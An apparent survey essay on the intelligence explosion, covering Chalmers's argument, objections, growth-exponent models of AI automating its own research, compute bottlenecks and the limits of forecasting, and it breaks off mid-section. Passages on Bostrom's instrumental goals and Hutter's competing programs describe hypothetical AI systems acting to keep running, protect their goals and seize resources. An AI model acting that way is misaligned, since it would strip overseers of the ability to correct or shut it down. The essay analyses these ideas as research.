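"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument allows much more time than most discussions of a singularity do. Every step also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

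Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, so in principle people can build something that copies what it does. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Allen and Greaves's complexity brake is an objection to the words "before long" in this premise.

Premise 2 depends on whether people build AI by a method they can extend. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to extend that method to produce a genius. Brain emulation has the same weakness, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Chalmers thought machine learning could be extended, since developers could improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

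Most of the dispute is about premise 3, which depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis fails if each generation brings a smaller percentage gain than the last. Chalmers defended it with the example of Alan Turing, who was, on some scale, only modestly more capable than an average person but could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important.

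Chalmers doubted that human-level AI would arrive within three decades, and he thought diminishing returns might be the most serious obstacle inherent in intelligence itself. But he thought people or the machines choosing not to continue was the most likely thing to stop an explosion.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, but he disputes premise 3. An explosion needs fast growth that continues through many rounds of improvement, and most fast growth slows down, as world population growth did. He therefore thinks that anyone who predicts an explosion needs unusually strong evidence.

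He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easy fish are caught first and each later one takes longer. An AI may be a better researcher than a person, but it too would find each discovery harder than the last, which in Bostrom's terms means that recalcitrance rises. If recalcitrance rose in proportion to intelligence in the example above, a thousandfold gain would take more than 2,000 years.

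Bostrom argued that recalcitrance could fall because computing power had doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, and cites economists who found that keeping Moore's law going took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He is right about the history, but this weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to, because Bostrom's recalcitrance is effort per unit gained, not per doubling. The number of transistors on a chip rose more than a millionfold over the same period, so each extra transistor still took far less effort to add.

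Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends on the separate claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware improves. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling.

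Whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale, though. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear gain in Elo points is an exponential gain in odds. Chalmers had already noted that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version of that measure, such as its logarithm.

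He suggested replacing the general measure with a specific ability that might amplify itself, such as programming. The first question is then whether better programmers can build systems that program better still. The second is whether programming ability brings other abilities people care about, such as doing science. This is an improvement because researchers can investigate these questions instead of arguing about the word "intelligence". The approach still needs a sensible scale for programming ability, and it allows for the disappointing outcome that machines become superb programmers and little else.

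The usual reply to the objection that ideas get harder to find is that the number of researchers grows too. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from evidence on past research that, once AI does AI research, this feedback could outweigh diminishing returns. Progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, provided research effort grows quickly enough, but verbal argument alone can't settle whether it would.

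Thorstad next objects that bottlenecks could limit how much AI progress speeds up. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process will never run more than ten times faster. Chip factories, mines and power stations take time to build. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* considered a list of such bottlenecks and judged none likely to prevent an explosion. That seems too confident, since one serious bottleneck would be enough to slow progress. But Thorstad's own example allows a tenfold speed-up, and ten years of AI progress in one year would be a very large change even if the speed-up went no further.

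Physical limits mean that an intelligence explosion would have to end, but they leave open whether it would end just above human ability or far beyond it. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so they cannot keep shrinking for long. Chalmers agrees that physics rules out infinite intelligence, but sees little reason to think that evolution stopped close to the maximum. Evolution was constrained by the need for brains to fit through the birth canal and run on food.

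### Chollet on intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming tool Keras, objected to the idea of intelligence that the argument assumes. In a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that a mind is always adapted to a particular body, environment and culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days, and children who grow up without human company never acquire language. Very intelligent people do not take over the world, which suggested to him that circumstances limit what people achieve more than intelligence does. He also argued that civilisation, rather than any one person, produces AI, so a single superhuman machine could not build a machine more intelligent than itself, just as no single person could build a superhuman one.

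In an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet said that recursive self-improvement is real, but that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. His example is science, which has more researchers and better tools than ever but, in his view, still advances at a roughly steady pace.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on the intelligence explosion since the 1990s, replied to the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered that the real world contains only a small, orderly subset of those problems. His example was a simple rule for predicting coin flips,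 which puts the chance of another head at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. The rule starts by treating heads and tails as equally likely, learns any bias within a few hundred flips, and loses very little if the coin is fair. A method can therefore be general in every way that matters here without being good at every conceivable problem.

His reply to the point about clever people is also strong. The smartest people have almost the same brain as everyone else, so they tell us little about what a very different mind could do. By the same reasoning, a chimpanzee could look at the cleverest chimpanzees and conclude that nobody would ever walk on the Moon. On civilisation, he pointed out that people had built up their knowledge of Go over centuries, and that the program AlphaGo Zero overtook all of it in three days by playing against itself.

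The Go example is weaker than Yudkowsky suggested, because everything AlphaGo Zero needed was inside the computer. It could play millions of games, and the result of each was available immediately. Some AI research gives feedback this quickly, such as testing whether a new piece of code runs faster, which a program can do in seconds. Other research is much slower, such as training a large model for months to find out whether an idea works. Chollet's objection is strongest where a machine must wait for the results of real-world experiments.

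Yudkowsky accepted that making AI researchers a thousand times faster would not make progress a thousand times faster, and guessed fifty times instead. He also broadly agreed that recent science had not been accelerating, but blamed human institutions and expected a single machine to avoid their problems. He offered little evidence for that, and a machine made of thousands of cooperating copies might well develop problems of its own.

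Chollet has since proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. He built a set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, to test this. In 2025 remarks collected by the programmer Simon Willison, Chollet called it the most basic test of fluid intelligence possible and said that a system that passes has at least some. Critics and supporters can use the test as a common measure, though it sets a low standard.

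### Which premises evidence could settle

Premise 1 is a factual claim, but it is hard to assess because Chalmers compared AI with an average person as if each had a single level of ability. Language models write code much better than the average person, while machines remain clumsy at physical jobs that most people can do. Whether AI in his sense already exists depends partly on how one weighs those abilities, which further tests cannot settle.

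Premise 2 is easier to check, because developers can train a system for longer or make it larger and see whether it improves. If it does, the method is extendible. Researchers can also test part of premise 3 by measuring how much each generation of AI contributes to building the next, and whether a given gain in ability produces a larger or smaller gain in the following round. Ord lists some early examples that such a test could use, including AI systems that found better algorithms for training neural networks and for multiplying matrices.

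Such measurements only cover existing systems. Returns might hold up for five generations and collapse in the sixth. Thorstad raises this objection to Chalmers's Turing example, which comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Evidence can show that an explosion has started or that improvement is already slowing, but it can't show in advance how far an explosion would go.

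Unlike the other conditions, "absent defeaters" depends on whether governments, companies or the machines themselves would choose to halt the process. Nobody has made those choices yet, and the results of the measurements may change what people choose.

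## What mathematical models say about runaway improvement

Whether AI research would speed up or run short of ideas is partly a question about the size of one exponent. Let A be the ability of an AI system on some scale, and suppose that the speed at which A improves depends on how high it already is:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here k is a constant and p is the *growth exponent*. Kremer's equation for world population has this form, with p equal to 2.

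Each doubling of A multiplies its percentage growth rate by 2^(p − 1), so the next doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the last. If p is 1, every doubling takes the same time and A grows exponentially. If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If p is above 1, each takes less time, and the times add up to a finite total, so A reaches infinity on a definite date. The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes a year.

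| p | Second doubling takes | A grows about a thousandfold in | A reaches infinity in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 1,023 years | never |
| 0.5 | 17 months | 75 years | never |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years | never |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 2 | 6 months | just under 2 years | 2 years |

Near the borderline of p = 1, two curves can look similar for years even though they lead to very different outcomes. A thousandfold gain takes about 14 years when p is 0.9 and seven and a half years when p is 1.1. The growth rate of the first curve keeps falling, while the second curve reaches infinity at the end of year 15.

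### When AI does the research

Recent work gets p from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for researchers getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.5, a lab needs four times as many researchers to double its rate of progress. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as A rises. If β is 1, a team of fixed size adds the same amount to A every year, so A's percentage growth rate falls. With a fixed number of researchers, any β above zero makes growth slower than exponential.

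Now let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work a given stock of computers can do, and let AI do all the research. The amount of research labour is then the stock of computers, C, multiplied by A. Putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

so p = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, because better software then adds researchers faster than ideas get harder to find. Economists usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, the *returns to research effort*. If r is 1, doubling the total research effort doubles software efficiency. If r is 2, it quadruples it.

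Papers on this subject use the letter r for different quantities, which causes a lot of confusion. Ord uses it for the exponent called p here, while most economists use it for λ/β, as this report does. Because p − 1 = β(r − 1), the two quantities pass 1 together but usually differ. The value of r therefore determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on β. If r is 1.4, for example, p is 1.4 when β is 1 but only 1.1 when β is 0.25.

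### Solomonoff's infinity, with and without a floor

Ray Solomonoff, who helped found the mathematical theory of machine learning, worked out an early model of this kind. In a simplified version, AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and their first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. The doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years in total, so computers become infinitely fast at the end of year 4. Since each doubling takes half as long as the last, this is the case where p is 2.

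The original model in Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, also includes money. The community of computer scientists, human and artificial, grows as people buy more machines, and computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of that community. Solomonoff started from a price that halved every four years, and assumed it would halve every two years once the machines matched the human computer scientists. The model then reaches infinity after about 4.6, 11 or 21.5 years, where each case assumes a tenth of the spending of the one before. He thought the 11-year case realistic, which puts infinity at about 2036 if the hardware takes forty years from 1985 to become cheap enough.

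Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations are breaking down. He expected growth by a factor of at least 100 in those 11 years.

One small change removes the infinity. Suppose no doubling can take less than a month, because the new machines have to be built and tested. The doublings then take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and one month each after that. At the end of year 4, computers are about 90 times faster than at the start. From then on they get 4,096 times faster every year, which is ordinary exponential growth.

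### Why the length of each round matters

That floor was on the doubling time. In an August 2026 paper, Ord argues that the *generation time*, the time one full round of the loop takes, matters more. An AI system can't help build its successor until it exists, so improvement comes in steps, whereas the equations above treat it as smooth.

For example, suppose a system starts with an ability of 1, and each year its ability increases by the square of its current value. Its ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in five years. That is much faster than exponential growth, but every value is finite. In the continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², ability reaches infinity at the end of the first year, when it has only reached 2 in the stepwise version.

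Ord proves a theorem about such stepwise growth. If round n takes a time T_n and adds an amount ΔA_n, ability reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when two conditions hold:

- the times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total, and
- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up without limit.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. If rounds take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on, they shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and there is a singularity even if the gains shrink as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. A mathematical singularity therefore depends much more on rounds getting shorter than on gains getting bigger.

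A smooth equation can also produce growth faster than any exponential without a singularity, as in Kurzweil's double exponential. If dA/dt = f(A), the time A takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from its starting value to infinity. This time is finite for f(A) = A^p when p is above 1, and infinite for f(A) = A log A, which gives double exponential growth. Faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity is rare among smooth equations, but it is the normal result of increasing returns when each round of improvement has a minimum length.

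Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's chips might take decades, and improving pretraining takes months. A model can redesign the program that runs it as an agent in seconds, but that changes only a small part of the system, so the gains would probably run out quickly. He sketches a plausible explosion in four phases:

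1. People do the research, and ability grows exponentially at today's speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the rounds, so the growth rate itself rises.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate.
4. Ability approaches some ceiling, and the whole curve turns out to be an S-curve.

This picture assumes that each round improves the system by a constant percentage. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which also models a delay between research and deployment, puts the start of self-amplifying growth at a stability boundary rather than at a particular level of intelligence. At that boundary, each gain in research ability begins to outweigh the rising difficulty of further progress.

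These results make it hard to identify a singularity from data. Suppose a measure of AI ability, A, grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date, yet an analyst might naturally fit a curve with p above 1 to the same data and predict a date for a singularity. Whether there is a singularity depends on how returns behave as ability keeps rising, and a few years of measurements cover only a small part of that range. Ord still counts measured returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and suggests that AI companies should report their generation times.

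### How much progress might speed up

The most prominent recent use of these equations is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the paper in which Hinton and Bengio gave their warning in September. It describes a loop that needs no new chips or factories, in which better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce that produces still better AI systems.

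The workforce of AI researchers could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one test, models produced about 500,000 tokens during a research task of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens used per task gives 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. It is far from certain, however, that an AI system as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's systems, as this calculation assumes.

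They base r on *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which Ho and Whitfill wrote for the research group Epoch AI. The paper compares the growth rates of output and input in language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning. Output is software efficiency, measured by how much less computing power people need each year to train a model to a given standard. Input is the number of research papers published in the field. Central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90 per cent intervals are 1.1 to 3.2 for language models, 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision and 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning, so r could easily be below 1 in the last two fields.

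Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. Language models use many ideas from computer vision, for instance, and a count of language papers misses the work behind those ideas. Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing budget since late 2022. Their figures for that method give an r of about 0.96.

Chan and colleagues then calculated how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation if only diminishing returns slowed it. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so p is 1.39, and each doubling of software efficiency takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times faster than at the start.

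The calculation is correct, but it depends on more than r. In Jones's model λ shouldn't be above 1, since a value of 1.40 means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. They say the data can't determine λ and β separately, but hope the ratio is still about right. However, how fast progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, not their ratio. With the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and 44 months if λ is 0.5. The original equation also reaches infinity at about 19 months, only two months after the tenfold speed-up, so the forecast uses the equation close to the point where it must fail.

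### Computing power as a bottleneck

Chan and colleagues name four kinds of friction that could slow the loop: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and work that simply takes time. The estimates of r concern only diminishing returns.

The dispute about computing power is whether clever researchers can keep making progress without more of it. AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, so a million of them sharing today's machines might spend most of their time waiting for results. But they might also choose better experiments, or learn as much from small ones.

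Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, labour can replace computing power well enough for research to keep growing on a fixed stock of computers, and an explosion still requires r above 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of computers limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as the field advances, and hardly anyone believes they do.

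Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. They compared computing power per employee with wages and the price of renting chips. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies responded by using much more computing per employee, that suggests computing and employees are good substitutes.

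The first version of their model gave a σ of 2.58, which would allow an explosion. The second version assumed that progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models kept growing, so each such experiment became more expensive even as computing got cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

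The data aren't good enough to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, following a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant in the version meant to measure that number's effect. The first version's result is also sensitive to how the price of computing is calculated. When they used another method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1.

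Ho and Whitfill show how much this matters even in the intermediate case, where σ is 1. Computing accounts for about two-thirds of research spending at the leading companies, so AI labour would supply only the remaining third of the growth in research effort. That cuts every estimate of r to a third, so the highest falls from 1.9 to about 0.6. They suggest experiments to settle the question, such as randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and measuring how much they discover.

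Software progress could still speed up greatly despite a bottleneck. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson worked through a case in which σ is about 0.83. In that case, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. That limit rules out a singularity, but it allows about thirty years of progress in one year, which most people would consider an explosion.

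### Data, human tasks and waiting

A shortage of data would affect some subjects more than others. Chan and colleagues expect internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. Models can make up for this in subjects where automatic checks are available, such as mathematics, programming and much AI research. Biology depends more on slow experiments, so AI could get much better at improving itself without improving as quickly at biology.

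*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the most detailed model of tasks that are hard to automate. In this model, AI can do only some research tasks, but that share rises over time, as does the amount of work AI does per unit of computing. Both must rise quickly enough for an explosion. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. If it only learns to do more tasks, the same computers have to cover more work, and the total workforce doesn't grow.

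Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimated the automated share from METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On his assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still have to do. His central estimate of the return on the automation side is 3.45, well above the required 1. On the efficiency side it is only 1.07, because efficiency has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year and the number of researchers has been growing almost as fast. The 95 per cent intervals, 0.6 to 8.2 for automation and 0.45 to 2.5 for efficiency, both include values too low for an explosion.

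When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, since the inputs are rough and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. The rate of efficiency growth accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten, so better measurements would reduce the uncertainty considerably.

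Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the condition in terms that companies could measure, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling training efficiency has raised this score by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must roughly double research productivity, an increase of about 15 per cent per point. Based on engineers' reports of working with AI, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual increase has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared, and is rising.

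In these mathematical models, progress can also speed up for a while and then stall, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". If AI can improve only some of the processes involved in training an AI system, the rest limit the total gain, as in Thorstad's example of a process that can never run more than ten times faster. Progress would then stall until AI could improve the other processes too. Someone measuring returns during the spurt could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

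Delays from work that takes time, such as training, are a practical example of Ord's generation time. Training a leading model can take three months or more. By the end of the 17-month calculation, software efficiency is doubling about every two weeks, so a single training run would span several doublings. Developers can shorten each round of improvement by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by making training faster, but nobody knows how short the rounds can get.

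Long training runs would slow the early acceleration only modestly. If the pace of research in the same equation changes only when a new model arrives every three months, the tenfold speed-up comes after about 21 months instead of 17. The difference is small because each new model brings a bigger gain than the last. A fixed delay therefore keeps the pace from becoming infinite in finite time, but it doesn't prevent a very rapid rise.

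### What A measures

In most of these models, A represents efficiency, so a rise in A means more copies of an AI researcher, each no more intelligent than before. The models are nonetheless often described as models of an intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill point out that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely stay on topic, would probably have little effect on the world. Tadepalli similarly objects that in Jones's model, enough first-year computer science students can always replace one outstanding researcher.

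Leaving out intelligence could bias the results in either direction. If a slightly more intelligent researcher is worth a thousand ordinary ones, research effort would grow faster than it does in the models. But intelligence may have grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would make r lower.

Efficiency can refer to the computing power needed to run a model or to train one. The first affects how many AI researchers a company can run, but the published estimates of r mostly use the second. Chan and colleagues don't know whether returns are similar for the two. They also note that software and computing power grew together in the past, and that some software improvements, including the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains only in very large training runs. Estimates based on that period may therefore overstate how much progress software improvements would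 produce on a fixed stock of computers.

Whether progress counts as exponential depends on the scale used to measure it, as it does with chess ratings. The choice of scale matters less for singularities, because if A goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm. Ord shows that a singularity remains under any change of scale that keeps unlimited growth unlimited.

A singularity can still disappear when progress is measured on a different scale. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. A system that fails once in a hundred tasks averages 100 tasks between failures, and one that fails once in a thousand averages 1,000. If the second system stops failing altogether, its average becomes infinite, but its success rate rises only from 99.9 to 100 per cent. METR's time horizon behaves in much the same way. An infinite time horizon would mean that an AI system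 could complete any task of the kind in METR's tests, however long. The system might still be poor at learning from a few examples or at work that can't be checked automatically, and another system might do the same tasks with far less computing power.

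## Arguments that the transition cannot be foreseen

People who call the singularity unpredictable may mean that nobody can know whether it will happen, when it will happen, or what the world will be like afterwards. Vinge strongly claimed only the last of these. He thought that if superhuman intelligence was possible, competition would produce it, because a country that banned it would only make sure that someone else got it first. He said that if the singularity was not going to happen, computer hardware would level off in the early 2000s because designers could not automate their increasingly complex work. He expected the singularity between 2005 and 2030, although he suspected that the researchers who set it off might believe they were "just tweaking some parameters".

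### Vinge's wall

Vinge first encountered the problem while writing fiction. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, quotes his account of trying to write a story about a person with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

A novelist can make a character stronger or richer than any real person, but can't give that character an idea no human could have, because the novelist would have to think of it first. By 1993 Vinge thought that science fiction writers faced "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place what they couldn't imagine millions of years ahead, but now even stories about interplanetary empires seemed to lie beyond the wall.

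How hard the transition is to foresee depends on the kind of mind that produces it. Vinge called a mind "weakly superhuman" if it was like ours but ran much faster, and doubted that this was the important case. A dog's mind running at enormous speed would probably never arrive at a human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. However, most mathematical models of an intelligence explosion describe an increase in the number of AI researchers, not in their intelligence. People could not keep up with such a workforce, but given enough time they could probably understand any one of its results.

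In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned Vinge's intuition into a short proof. He argues that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as intelligent. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence.

The proof rules out only predicting every decision unaided. Many decisions are easy, and a superintelligence would make the same choice as anyone else. In noughts and crosses, for example, it could not play better than a careful child. People can also use tools. If a program always gives the same output for the same input, even someone who is not clever can predict its output perfectly by running a second copy. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes the proof's argument about the chess computer Deep Blue, but limits it to prediction "without machine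 aid".

Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for deciding whether a program will behave in a given way. But the theorem applies to unintelligent programs as well as intelligent ones, and it still allows proofs about particular programs.

Vinge himself later made a weaker claim. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, an exchange Hanson organized in 1998, Vinge said that progress after the singularity would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. That is much easier to defend than "unknowable", and it leaves room for some predictions.

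### Predicting the win without the moves

Chess provides an example of such predictions. In *Belief in Intelligence* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky imagines watching Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, play an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so he would guess the same move for either of them in any position. Knowing that Kasparov is better therefore doesn't help him predict the next move, only who will probably win.

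Arbital adds an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue to the example. Suppose that Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you can't tell which it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5 per cent. RandomBlue picks its moves at random using your probabilities. You then make the same predictions about each program's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move by Deep Blue probably means that it has seen something you missed and your position is worse than you thought, whereas a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

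A forecaster can know more about the result than about any step toward it. Vinge's argument is about the steps, so it doesn't show that the result is unforeseeable.

But the chess forecast depends on knowing what the player wants. In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive because he knows his friend wants him to catch the flight. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the program, but developers of language models shape behaviour indirectly, through training, and can't look up a model's goals in the same way. Even if we know the goal, we may not be able to predict how it will be reached. In chess only the result matters, but elsewhere people also care about the means, such as whether the friend drives dangerously.

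### What different goals have in common

Bostrom answers that we can predict some things about a superintelligence without knowing its final goal. In his 2014 book he argued that many different final goals imply the same intermediate ones. A machine whose goal is to cure cancer and a machine whose goal is to count grains of sand will both do better if they keep running, keep their goals and have plenty of energy and computers. Arbital illustrates the idea with a giant alien machine. If we found superconducting cables in it, we could guess that they carried electricity efficiently, even if we didn't know what the electricity was for.

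Bostrom had already argued against Vinge's wall in the 1998 discussion. In a comment that Yampolskiy quotes at length, Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would spread into space in a sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also suggested that its makers' values would determine what it did with the matter it reached, so a forecaster should study what influential people want. This approach works only if the makers manage to give the machine their values, which Bostrom later came to see as the hardest part.

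In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter reaches a similar prediction through natural selection. He imagines a society of intelligent programs that can copy and modify themselves. Whatever goals they start with, the programs that try to acquire computing resources will tend to get more of them and spread, while the others die out. This argument requires many competing programs, but none of them has to work out which intermediate goals would serve its final one. Hutter accepts that a single mind, or a world government strong enough to suppress competition, could produce a very different and more peaceful society.

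Bostrom's version has an exception too, since a machine that only wants to win one chess game by this evening has little use for vast resources. The prediction is strongest for open-ended, long-term goals. Knowing an agent's intermediate goals also leaves most details of its behaviour unknown. Nearly everyone finds money useful, which helps economists predict how people will respond to a pay rise, but not what they will spend it on. Yampolskiy goes further than Bostrom and reduces all intermediate goals to one, becoming the most intelligent agent possible. This seems too strong, because a machine that is already intelligent enough for its task may gain more from another power station than from more intelligence.

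Physics allows some further predictions about what a superintelligence will not do. Chemists understand their subject well enough to be confident that nobody, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold by a chemical reaction. Human psychology is much less well understood, so a machine might well find new ways to persuade people.

### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper made a more general argument that does not involve superhuman minds. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued against the belief, which he found in Marxism, that history follows laws that allow long-range prophecy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can scientifically predict their own future knowledge, so nobody can predict the future course of history.

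The second step is convincing when applied to the content of a discovery, because anyone who could state next year's proof today would already have it. But people can often predict that a discovery will come, or roughly what it will make possible, without knowing what it is. Chip makers planned for decades around a rising number of transistors without knowing all the inventions they would need.

Popper's distinction between laws and trends is more damaging to singularity forecasts. A law holds wherever its conditions are met, but a trend can stop when the conditions behind it change. Von Foerster's population curve failed in this way once people chose to have fewer children. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is a trend in this sense, despite its name, so extrapolating it carries the same risk.

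Popper thought that ordinary scientific predictions are conditional, of the form "if one thing happens, another will follow." Astronomers can predict an eclipse unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, and neither is true of human society. The mathematical models of an intelligence explosion also make conditional predictions. They can show that progress accelerates if AI does all the research, returns are high enough and nothing else gets in the way, but not that those conditions will hold.

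Popper's argument applied to 1957 as much as it does to 2026, so it gives no reason to expect prediction to fail at any particular date. It does suggest that people can foresee fewer years ahead as research speeds up. If they can usually foresee about ten years of progress at the current pace, and progress becomes ten times faster, they can foresee only about one year. Prediction would then become gradually harder, even if no machine had thoughts beyond human understanding.

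### What an outside observer would see

Hutter asks whether people could recognise an intelligence explosion while it was happening. He first imagines an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter turns into better and better computers. At first, people outside could record the society of programs running on these computers and study it in slow motion, though they would fall further and further behind. Eventually their recorders would be too slow to capture it. They could still measure crude physical properties, but Hutter doubts that they would connect these with intelligence.

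He supports this with a result from information theory that perfectly compressed data look exactly like random noise. An efficient society would compress its data to save memory, so the most advanced society might seem from outside to be doing nothing meaningful.

The programs might not notice anything either. If they and their surroundings sped up equally, life would feel the same to them, except that the outside world would seem to slow down. If extra computing power went into more programs instead of faster ones, no individual would become more intelligent. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable and asks whether one would really have happened if nobody experienced it.

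The noise argument applies to the programs' messages, not their actions. A bank's encrypted traffic also looks like noise, but anyone can see the bank open a branch. In Hutter's outward explosion, more and more matter becomes computers. People would certainly notice this, because they would be competing with the computers for resources and would probably have to flee. Hutter is also describing a late stage, and he gives no reason why people would miss the beginning, when they would still be building the machines and buying the electricity.

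### When improvements arrive at random

The difficulty of predicting a date is largely separate from all this. Li and colleagues studied it by modifying the growth equation that Chan and colleagues used so that improvements arrive one at a time, at random.

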